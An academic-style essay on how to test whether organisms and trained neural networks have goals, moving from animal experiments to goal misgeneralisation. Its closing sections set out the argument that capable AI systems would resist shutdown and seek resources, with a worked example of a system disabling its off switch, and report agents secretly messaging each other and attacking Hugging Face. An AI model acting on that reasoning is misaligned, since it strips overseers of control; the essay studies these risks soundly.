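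McShea (2023) accepts that these criteria apply widely. He argues that most evolutionary trends would count as goal-directed to some degree under a theory of goal-directedness built around them, although biologists generally deny that evolution has goals.

The measures are more useful once the goal is settled. Lee and McShea suggest using them to find out whether one species of migrating bird is more persistent than another, or whether people become less persistent when they are tired. The formulas don't yet work for a hare running from a fox, because they require something for the animal to approach.

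### Accepting a loss now for a larger gain later

A marble in a bowl only rolls downhill, so a small dip partway down the side may keep it from reaching the bottom. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, treats the ability to get past such dips as a mark of goal-directed behaviour. A goal-directed system accepts a short-term loss for a larger gain later, just as a person may walk away from a destination to get round a wall. It also has to climb in the right direction, since random shaking would free some marbles too.

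Watson measures the gain by what the system's parts tend to do anyway. Suppose two neighbouring cells can each be in an old or a new state, and each changes state only if doing so reduces the strain between them.

| First cell | Second cell | Strain |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4 |
| New | Old | 5 |
| Old | New | 5 |
| New | New | 1 |

If both cells start in the old state, neither changes, because changing alone would raise the strain from 4 to 5. But if the cells develop a connection that makes one of them change anyway, the other follows, and the strain falls to 1. The separate cells were already acting to reduce strain, and the connected pair reduces it further. Watson would therefore call the pair more of an agent than its parts, whether or not a cell is an agent itself.

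His biological example is the body, where we assume that each cell's goal is to survive and reproduce. The cells hold back from reproducing freely, yet tens of trillions of them survive together for decades on dry land, which single-celled organisms don't normally manage.

This criterion is better than persistence and plasticity at ruling out the ground as a falling animal's goal, because the animal gives up nothing in order to fall. But it still doesn't identify goals from behaviour alone. Watson acknowledges that whether an organism is an agent, and to what degree, can depend on which goals we assign to its parts. He also accepts that a ball with enough momentum to roll through a dip has a very slight degree of agency.

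An organism can accept a short-term loss without foreseeing the gain. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, and lose sight of it on the way. Okasha describes experiments which found that they follow a simple rule, turning according to whether they can see horizontal lines. They seem to scan the route before they start, as if they were planning, but a biologist who explained the detour by a plan would be wrong about how the spider reaches its prey.

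### Situations no ancestor met

In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues reserve "agency" for activity that an organism starts itself and that neither physics nor an evolved routine fully determines in advance. This definition excludes apparently purposeful processes that are physically inevitable, such as the diffusion of small molecules into a cell, or that are evolved routines, such as the copying of DNA.

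They propose putting cells in situations that their ancestors can't have met, to see whether they find new ways of behaving that consistently suit the challenge. They give three examples:

- social bacteria on surfaces with an artificial texture
- cancer cells in abnormal versions of the material that surrounds cells in the body
- "biobots" in mazes

Biobots are clusters of several thousand cells that researchers take from frog embryos. They can swim through mazes and gather loose cells into new clusters. Selection can't have favoured maze-solving in biobots, because they didn't exist until researchers made them.

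But selection did shape the cells' ability to move, and that ability alone may be enough to get a cluster through a maze. To check, researchers could send lifeless particles of the same size through the maze, driven at the same speed. If the particles got through as often as the biobots, researchers would not need to suppose that the biobots were finding their way.

Newman and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with single cells, which can seem to be heading for a chemical when the chemical only makes them move faster in random directions. The persistence formula would help here, because cells that only speed up should move towards the chemical about as often as away from it, so P would be close to zero.

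They concede that these experiments probably wouldn't convince a committed determinist, who holds that earlier causes determine everything an organism does. No experiment on behaviour could convince a determinist, because there might always be a cause that nobody has found. The experiments are better suited to testing a more modest claim, that an organism can respond usefully to a problem selection never specifically prepared it for. Even then, a useful new response may be consistent with several goals.

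### Whether animals choose consistently

Economists' concept of a rational agent provides a test that doesn't require knowing the organism's goal. If an animal always maximises the same thing, its preferences should be transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Its preference between A and B also shouldn't depend on whether C is available, because adding C doesn't change the value of A or B to the animal.

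Thomas Waite tested transitivity in grey jays, North American birds that store food. The jays had to go into a tube to fetch raisins, and could choose between two of these options at a time:

- one raisin, 28 cm inside
- two raisins, 42 cm inside
- three raisins, 56 cm inside

They preferred one raisin to two, and two to three, presumably because they disliked going further into the tube. They should therefore have preferred one raisin to three, but they didn't.

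Sharoni Shafir, Waite and Brian Smith then tested the effect of a third option on grey jays and honeybees. The jays again fetched raisins from tubes, while the bees visited artificial flowers. In both species, adding a relatively poor option changed the animals' preference between the original two. Suppose an animal chooses A 60 times in 100 and B 40 times. If a poor third option takes 10 choices without changing the preference between A and B, we would expect 54 choices of A and 36 of B. If the animal chose each 45 times instead, the third option would have changed how it compared them.

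Andrew Hurly and a colleague found a similar effect in wild rufous hummingbirds. They offered the birds three kinds of artificial flower that gave the same amount of nectar on average but differed in how much it varied. When the birds chose between two kinds, they preferred the less variable one, but when they had all three, they preferred the one with intermediate variability.

These results suggest that the animals compare the options with each other instead of giving each one a fixed value. If so, they aren't rational agents in the economists' sense, at least for these choices. But an experimenter can also produce such a result by accident. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, a poor third option changed starlings' choices when it also led to a difference in the birds' state, such as how hungry they were. The effect disappeared when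 the experimenters removed that difference.

We could also count the choices as rational by describing the options more finely. "One raisin when the alternative is two" and "one raisin when the alternative is three" could be different options with different values. But if we always allow this, any set of choices will fit some utility function, so no organism can fail the test.

If an animal's preferences are truly inconsistent, no single scale of value explains its choices, but the animal can still have goals. A jay with such preferences, for example, is still trying to get raisins.

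Consistent choices don't show what an organism's goal is. The male fruit flies that ranked females in a single order also maximised their number of offspring, but they could have been seeking either offspring or some feature of the females that is correlated with laying many eggs.

### What an insect on a car is looking for

Insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets have fallen into an ecological trap, where a cue that used to lead animals to good habitat now leads them to bad habitat. Light reflected from dark water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side, and many water insects use this to find ponds and streams. Glass, asphalt and dark paint can polarise light in the same way.

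György Kriska and colleagues investigated this in the 1990s with mayflies that were laying eggs on a dry road. The mayflies came to test surfaces of shiny black plastic, which polarises light strongly, but not to materials that reflect light without polarising it in this way.

The mayfly could be seeking polarised light, water or surviving offspring. In a natural stream, these three goals lead to the same behaviour. Okasha points out that when a behaviour has a chain of effects, which one we call its function is partly a matter of convention, and he thinks this is probably true of its goal too. In a trap, one effect no longer leads to the next, so an experimenter can test them separately. The table shows what a female insect should do in three experiments.

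| Experiment | If her goal is polarised light | If her goal is water | If her goal is offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees a dry polarising sheet and water that polarises weakly | Goes to the sheet | Goes to the sheet, by mistake | Goes to the sheet, by mistake |
| She touches the sheet and can feel that it is dry | Lays eggs there | Leaves | Leaves |
| She has learned that eggs die in a particular pond | Lays eggs there | Lays eggs there | Avoids the pond |

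Kriska's experiment resembles the one in the first row. It identified the cue mayflies follow, but an insect that wants water and mistakes plastic for it would behave the same as one that wants only polarised light. The second experiment would distinguish the two. Mayflies lay eggs on dry roads after landing on them, which is some evidence that they aren't seeking water itself. But they may be unable to feel that the road is dry, so the experimenter would first have to show that they respond to wetness in another situation.

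The third experiment would be impossible with mayflies, because most adults live for a few days at most and never find out what happens to their eggs. Since a female can't adjust her behaviour to what happens to them, offspring are a poor candidate for her goal, even though they explain why the behaviour evolved.

### Looking for the goal inside the organism

These experiments test whether an organism corrects its behaviour when it learns that it isn't getting what it was after. Psychologists have a standard version for rats. Okasha describes the criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson set out in 2001 for telling a goal-directed action from a habit. A typical experiment has three steps:

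1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter makes the food unattractive, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing it.

If the rat presses much less than before, its pressing depended on how much it currently wanted the food. If it presses as much as ever, it was acting from habit. Dickinson also requires the rat to notice when a different action starts to produce the food. He argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on a desire without being able to learn which action causes which result.

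The evidence for some birds is less direct. Scrub jays delay hiding food if other birds are watching, and choose places the others can't see. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing to lead predators away from their young, and adjust the performance to where the predator is and how it moves. The researchers who studied these birds concluded that the birds act on desires. That may be right, but the *Portia* spider is a reason to look first for a simpler rule that explains the behavior.

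Okasha's preferred account ties a goal to an inner state that represents it. Nagel objected to Mayr's similar idea of an inner programme, arguing that we judge whether behaviour is goal-directed without seeing any programme. Okasha replies that this confuses what a goal is with how we recognise one. A goal could be an inner state even if we usually have to infer it from behaviour. Still, the best test would be to find the inner state and change it.

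Neuroscientists have tested a claim about an insect's goal. In 2024 Gaby Maimon's laboratory at Rockefeller University reported on cells in the fruit fly's brain whose activity indicates the direction the fly is trying to keep. Other cells indicate the direction it is facing, and the brain compares the two to steer. By activating the first group artificially, the researchers could make the fly turn to a direction they had chosen. The experiment shows that an animal with a tiny brain can have a goal that an experimenter can detect and alter, though this goal is very simple and the experiment doesn't show why a fly would want to go that way.

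DiFrisco holds that we can't test claims about organisms' own goals unless the organisms can report their mental states. This is too strict, because the rat's behaviour at the lever shows whether it still wants the food, even though it can't report anything. These tests don't settle whether the rat's desires are like ours. Okasha argues that no experiment could detect the difference, if there is one, between really having intentions and behaving in every way as if one did.

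DiFrisco's doubts are more reasonable for organisms without nervous systems. *E. coli* has a detectable inner state that guides its swimming, because chemical tags on its receptors let it compare the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier. But the tags record where the cell has been, and don't represent a concentration or a place it is trying to reach. One can say it steers by the change in concentration, but there is less reason to say food is its goal.

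Goals are even harder to test for in plants. Knotweeds keep their leaf area roughly in proportion to their total mass, but this could result from several separate responses that selection has matched to each other. To show that the proportion is a goal, biologists could look for a signal inside the plant that tracks it, then change that signal and see whether the plant settles at a different proportion. If it did, and could get there either by making its leaves thinner or by growing more of them, depending on which the experimenter allowed, the plant would have something much like the fly's goal.

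## Whether trained neural networks are agents or only described as such

Researchers can read and change every inner state of a trained neural network, which nobody can do with a fly or a knotweed. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. Numbers called weights, often billions of them, determine the results of these calculations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on a measure that engineers chose.

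Engineers routinely call such systems agents. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on what they are referring to.

### Weights, running systems and characters

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Someone who asks whether a language model is an agent may mean any of these things:

- **The weights.** These are a file of numbers, which does nothing until a computer runs it.
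- **The running system.** This includes the network and the software around it, which may store memories and carry out actions such as sending emails.
- **The character.** This is whoever the text presents, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what a character does next. The character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. With a different description, the same weights would have produced plans for something else, so the party was not a goal of the weights. It is harder to say whether the running system had this goal or only the character did.

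*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) borrows Walsh's idea that an agent has a repertoire of ways to interact with its surroundings, and adds that agents learn to use their repertoires in new ways. Giving a running system an email account enlarges its repertoire without changing its weights, so on Walsh's account the running system is a better candidate for agency than the weights are.

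### The argument from self-maintenance

The organisational account, on which an organism's goals come from its own self-maintenance, gives a clear reason to deny that networks are agents. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) contrasts organisms with algorithms, which depend on tasks, data and a computing environment that people provide. He concludes that an algorithm either acts on someone else's behalf or does not act at all.

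Language models fit this description well. Nothing is good for a model in the way that glucose is good for a bacterium. The model's weights stay the same even if it answers every question wrongly, and technicians keep its computers running.

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) also denies that language models are autonomous agents. Barandiaran co-wrote the 2009 definition of agency that requires individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A language model doesn't clearly meet any of these requirements, because it doesn't produce the boundary between itself and its surroundings, it usually responds only when someone sends it text, and its standards of success come from training. Software that keeps calling the model and lets it use tools can make the running system a source of activity, but the system still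 doesn't produce its own boundary or standards.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, emphasise how precarious life is. They think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency, and that any agency machines appear to have is that of the people who made them.

Jaeger also doubts that algorithms can handle ill-defined problems, because everything they process is already data. This is a claim about ability, so it would be refuted if newer systems handled such problems, but better performance would not refute the argument from self-maintenance. A network could outperform people at every task without doing anything to keep itself in existence.

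The weakest step in the argument is the inference from where a goal came from to whose it is. Selection gave the male antechinus his drive to mate, but the drive is still his. Engineers also don't fully control what a network learns. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a network trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the network often went past it to the end, so if it had a goal, it was not the one its designers intended.

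Jaeger can reply that the network still had nothing at stake. That is true, but it matters only if a system must have something at stake to have goals, which the organisational account requires and Walsh's does not.

### The argument from explanation

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as acting on beliefs and desires. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of how things should be or rankings of possible outcomes, so neither requires a metabolism.

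List thinks Dennett's intentional stance makes agency depend too much on the observer. He therefore treats success in explaining a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires as evidence of agency rather than its definition. Similarly, we believe in gravity because assuming that it exists explains so much, but gravity is not defined by that success.

Critics say that talk of a network's goals is only a useful heuristic, because the network is really a mechanism. List replies that a person is also a physical system, and that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false. To find out which level contains the cause of an action, he asks what made the difference to it. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention is the cause, in his sense, if two things are true:

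- Without the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
- With the intention, she would also have raised it in other, similar circumstances.

The exact state of her neurons fails this test, as did the exact timing of signals in Potter and Mitchell's nerve cell example. If a network's actions likewise depend on a state that represents a goal, and not on the exact numbers that encode it, the goal belongs in the explanation of those actions.

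This is a better argument than the comparison with gravity. Every step of a network's calculation can be inspected, so agential explanation might be indispensable only to people who can't follow billions of steps. Whether a goal makes the difference to an action does not depend on how many of those steps an observer can follow.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) raises a further argument, based on cases in which a language model's text refers to something new. If a model coins a name for something and keeps using it for that thing, it can't have copied this use from its training text. The simplest explanation is that the model intends to refer to the thing. According to interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, these cases are direct evidence that the model has intentions.

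How much this should persuade someone depends on how confident they are in interpretationism. Suppose you give the theory a 40 per cent chance of being true, and think there is a 50 per cent chance that language models have intentions if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Your overall estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. If the naming cases raise the 50 per cent to 80 and change nothing else, your estimate rises to 38 per cent. The naming cases therefore matter, but most of the disagreement is about whether interpretationism is true.

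### Goals that belong to a character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. A language model has learned from many people's writing and can continue a conversation as any of many different characters. On this view, "the assistant wants to help" is true in much the same way as "Hamlet wants revenge".

"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who claims to have thought of an object has normally settled on one. A language model can play a character who has an object in mind, and answer each question consistently, without the network having chosen an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different one.

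This is a good reason not to credit a network with everything its character professes, but it is weaker when the system keeps records. If the software makes the model write down an object before the first question and consult the note at the end, the final answer will normally be the same each time. Similarly, when a party-planning system stores its plan, the character's goal helps explain what the running system does from day to day. By Dennett's standard, the running system then has that goal too.

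### Stable preferences

If goals belong only to the characters a network plays, they should change when the character changes, so a preference that persisted through every change would be better attributed to the network. Several groups have tested how stable language models' preferences are.

In a 2025 paper, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. The larger models chose more consistently, and a single utility function fitted their choices better. The same year, Ariba Khan and colleagues found that the preferences that models expressed in surveys of cultural values were highly unstable when the question format changed.

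Consistent choices don't necessarily reveal a preference. Suppose a network always picks the first option. Asked to choose between A and B, then B and C, then A and C, it picks A, B and A. These choices are transitive and rank A above B and B above C, but reversing the order within each question reverses the ranking. Asking every question in both orders would expose this rule. To attribute a preference to the network, researchers would also have to show that its choices stay the same when the questions are reworded or the network plays a different character.

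### Whether the system would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal test for agency. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would have adopted a different policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) had its actions affected the world differently. The test is an experimental version of the key step in Walsh's account, which is that an agent would have responded differently if a different response had served its goal.

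Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent

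If the mouse goes left, its chance is 30 per cent. The experimenter now changes the conditions and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change.

| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Ice reverses its choice 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Both changes together | 70% | 30% |

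A mouse that wants the cheese should go left after either change alone, but right after both. Something that always went right would fail the test, even though it does as well as possible under the original conditions.

Two further experiments identify the goal:

1. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, wherever it ends up. If it no longer adjusts to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.
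2. The experimenter makes the mouse's choice have no effect on anything. If the choice still changes whenever the cheese moves, the mouse isn't making the change in order to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone doesn't qualify, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded actions more likely, the same way. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, the network generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. They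 count the network together with its training process as an agent, because training would have produced a different network if the actions had had different effects.

Kenton and colleagues observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is largely true of *E. coli*, since only selection could stop it from making enzymes for a sugar it can't digest.

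A language model's weights may be frozen too, but we can tell it in words that something has changed. Suppose it has been copying files with a certain command, and we then tell it that the command now deletes them. If it switches to another command that makes copies, it has adapted without retraining, and the running system passes the test in this case. A critic can object that the network is still the same fixed function from text to text, so its policy hasn't changed.

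### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The mouse test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure based on Dennett's intentional stance.

In their version, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, there is no ice, and the mouse can see the cheese. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

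1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each possible rate of success, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. Here this means going towards the cheese with a fixed probability.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts the mouse. The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. The best prediction is 80 per cent towards the cheese, which scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
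4. Subtract the score for guessing at random, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. We can do the same for other mice.

| What the mouse does | Goal-directedness towards the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

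The last score is high because consistently avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

Unlike Kenton's test, the measure depends only on what the system does in the conditions where we observe it. If the cheese were always on the right, a wind-up toy that can only go right would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that would follow the cheese anywhere. Moving the cheese would distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a system's true goals should still predict its behaviour when conditions change.

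The difficulty of a goal also affects the score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid of 40 squares, the best possible behaviour scored lower for the goal of reaching it. More ways of behaving would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence of aiming for that area.

The score also depends on which outcomes we think to measure. Any machine with a fixed response to each input scores the maximum for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards producing its own text. A low score can be equally uninformative, because the system may be pursuing an outcome nobody thought to measure.

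### Whether the answer depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think problems like these make an objective measure impossible. They imagine MacDermott's mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering about is as good a strategy as any, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that doesn't. The measure gives the mouse a score of zero, but this isn't a serious problem because a low score was never supposed to prove that a goal is absent.

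Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want it now or at some point. Animals' goals are hard to identify because the same behavior fits several goals, and experiments can rule out only some of them.

A second mouse causes a different difficulty. If both want the same cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This limits what we can measure in practice, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

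Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can never attribute agency without first making choices that the system does not make for us. They consider four conditions, adapted mainly from Barandiaran's definition:

- **A boundary.** We could draw it around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers.
- **Being the source of its actions.** Kenton's test can give different answers depending on which variables we include. In the icy example, if we left out the cheese, the test would identify the mouse's position as its goal.
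- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting exactly that.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy responds to its inputs, so we can call it adaptive. We can also say that it never adapts, because the same input always gets the same response.

The last of these explains the dispute about the language model and the file command. The model adapts if adapting means doing something different when told something different, but not if it means changing the function from inputs to outputs.

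Some answers can still be better than others. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen the track, the speed is a matter of fact. Some frames also let us predict more than others, and Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between them, though they still call the choices arbitrary. Defenders of the organisational account would deny this for organisms, because a bacterium makes its own membrane and so marks its own boundary. They could accept it for neural networks, because we draw a network's boundaries wherever we find it useful.

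### A plan inside a puzzle-solving network

We can avoid some of these difficulties by looking inside the system. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their version has four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. Planning helps because a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

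The network learned over the course of 250 million moves, without any built-in model of what its moves would do. It behaved as if it planned, and it performed better with extra time to compute before moving, but it might instead have been following complicated rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to influence what it does. They looked for evidence of all three in the network.

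First they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's inner state. For each square of the grid, a probe took the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square and predicted whether the player would later push a box off it and, if so, in which of four directions. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the puzzle, so the network's state held information about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't extract from the puzzle.

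The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. As the network computed, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in one case the network replaced a short, unworkable route with a longer one that would work.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the plans inside the network and report that this let them steer its behaviour. This kind of evidence was missing for the *Portia* spider, which seems to plan its detours but apparently follows a simple rule.

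Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since different networks can achieve the same thing in different ways. But Bush and colleagues studied the changing activity inside a single network as it worked on a puzzle. It may be possible to find a plan in a particular network even if it is impossible to find one code for a goal that all networks share.

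Researchers can alter a network's inner states, which helps them investigate whether its agency exists only in an observer's description. If describing the network as having a plan were merely convenient, we would have no reason to expect that changing the state we call the plan would change the network's moves accordingly. Researchers can also test List's proposal by changing what a state represents and checking whether the action changes to match.

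Bush and colleagues' finding that a network plans doesn't answer Jaeger, because the network still does nothing to maintain itself. DiFrisco and Gawne could also say that Bush and colleagues had only found a mechanism, but List expects a goal to have a mechanism that implements it, so finding one doesn't show that the network lacks goals.

A plan also differs from a goal. The arrows represent how the network will move the boxes, but not what it is moving them for. Researchers could look for the goal by finding the state that marks certain squares as targets and changing it to mark an empty square instead. If the network then brought a box to that square, and found another way there when they blocked its route, the altered state would play the same role as the cells that set a fruit fly's direction.

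## What depends on calling a neural network an agent

If researchers found and changed a goal inside a network in this way, they would have good evidence that the network literally had one. Many people who ask whether networks are agents have more practical questions, such as what a network will do, whether it is dangerous, why it did something harmful, or who is to blame. Some of these questions matter only if the network really has goals, but for others it is enough that the network reliably behaves as if it did, even in untested situations.

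### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) describes the network that ran past a moved coin to the end of the level. The network still avoided enemies and obstacles, so its skill had not failed. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers trained it to pursue.

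In the coin game, the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but going right earned the same reward because the coin was always at the right-hand end. This differs from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. For example, human feedback made some systems better at convincing people that answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

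Training does little to correct such a stand-in if the situations that would expose it are rare, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is at the end of all but one in 1,000 levels. A network that ignores the coin but always reaches the end still averages at least 9.99 points. However, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the network's behaviour.

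Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that a network appears to pursue a different goal. They test for this by comparing the hypothesis that the network was heading for one of the squares in a grid with the hypothesis that it was following a fixed response for each position. When the network went to where the target used to be, its path was millions of times more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. When it got stuck after its starting point was changed, they put the probability that it was goal-directed at only 7 per cent.

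Even when a path is clearly goal-directed, we may not know what the goal is. The coin network might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the network went through it all 114 times it got there. The network's critic, the part that estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates beside the wall. A researcher who treated these estimates as the network's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there. An inner state that looks like a goal therefore helps to predict behaviour only if it controls what the network does.

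More recent work predicts the stand-in from a network's training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained networks to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the networks again with a different object. Afterwards, they put each network in mazes with two objects, usually a pair it had never encountered, and recorded which object it reached first.

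They tested whether a single score for each object could account for a network's choices. On their model, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the network should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the network should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The training had not required the networks to be this consistent.

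The networks also kept some of their first preferences after the second round of training. Brown and Young could predict a network's choices from its training history, using one model with 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 networks, each with 4.8 million weights. By Dennett's standard, that makes the preferences a real pattern. But Brown and Young did not find these preferences inside the networks, so their success shows that prediction requires only that the networks reliably behave as if they were agents.

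It isn't yet clear how reliable such predictions would be elsewhere. Brown and Young used one kind of network in simple mazes, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But Langosco's team had trained a network to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, so colour mattered more in that experiment.

### Whether capable systems will seek resources and resist shutdown

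A network that pursues the wrong goal may do more harm as it becomes more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system plans towards the wrong goal, a better understanding of the world can make it pursue that goal more competently.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever else they were designed to do. The argument has four premises:

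1. The system has a goal that lasts over time.
2. For most goals, having more resources and continuing to run make success more likely.
3. The system can recognise this and chooses its actions accordingly.
4. It has no other goal, such as obeying its operators, that outweighs the advantage.

The first, third and fourth premises all assume that the system has goals or acts on them, while the second is about the world. Suppose a system sorting invoices will succeed 90 per cent of the time if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent. If it could disable the switch, its chance of success would rise to 85 per cent, even though it would do the work slightly worse. The same calculation would apply to almost any other task.

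Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that something like the second premise holds in certain simplified environments, where keeping options open is the best way to pursue most possible goals. Their result concerns the best possible behaviour for each goal, so it doesn't show that training produces systems that behave this way. Designers can also try to make the fourth premise false. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a machine unsure of what its operator wants can have a reason to leave the switch alone, because the operator's decision to use it is evidence of what the operator wants.

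This argument doesn't depend on networks maintaining themselves as organisms do. On the organisational account, an organism has goals because it must keep itself going, whereas the system in this argument would keep itself going because it has a goal. Even if Jaeger is right that nothing is at stake for an algorithm, the algorithm might still disable the switch.

Critics can reply that harmful behaviour doesn't need a goal. A computer worm copies itself onto other machines without wanting anything. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network that gathered resources out of something like habit. It needed keys to open chests, but was rewarded only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth looking for another key. The researchers then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before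 opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it even headed for the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had.

The keys experiment supports the critics' reply, because the second premise explains only why a system would gather resources that are useful to it, and the keys weren't useful to the network. The network kept finding keys because training had rewarded it for this often enough. This also means a system could seek resources even if the argument from goals fails.

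The answer to this reply is that goals affect what happens when someone tries to stop the behaviour. A worm that spreads through one flaw in a program stops spreading when engineers fix the flaw, but a system that pursues an end by any available route will look for another way in, possibly one nobody has thought of. We would expect this persistence from the original argument, but not from a habit of collecting keys.

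This persistence is still a fact about behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a language model that might be trying to block administrators' access to its own weights, and doubt that there is a precise fact about whether it wants this. The administrators mainly need to know whether it would try something else if they closed one route. The resource-seeking argument therefore requires as-if agency that is reliable across many situations and over long periods, although a system can cause harm without either as-if or genuine agency.

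### Explaining what an AI system did

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of computer security tasks. The agents were language models with tools, and each was meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers.

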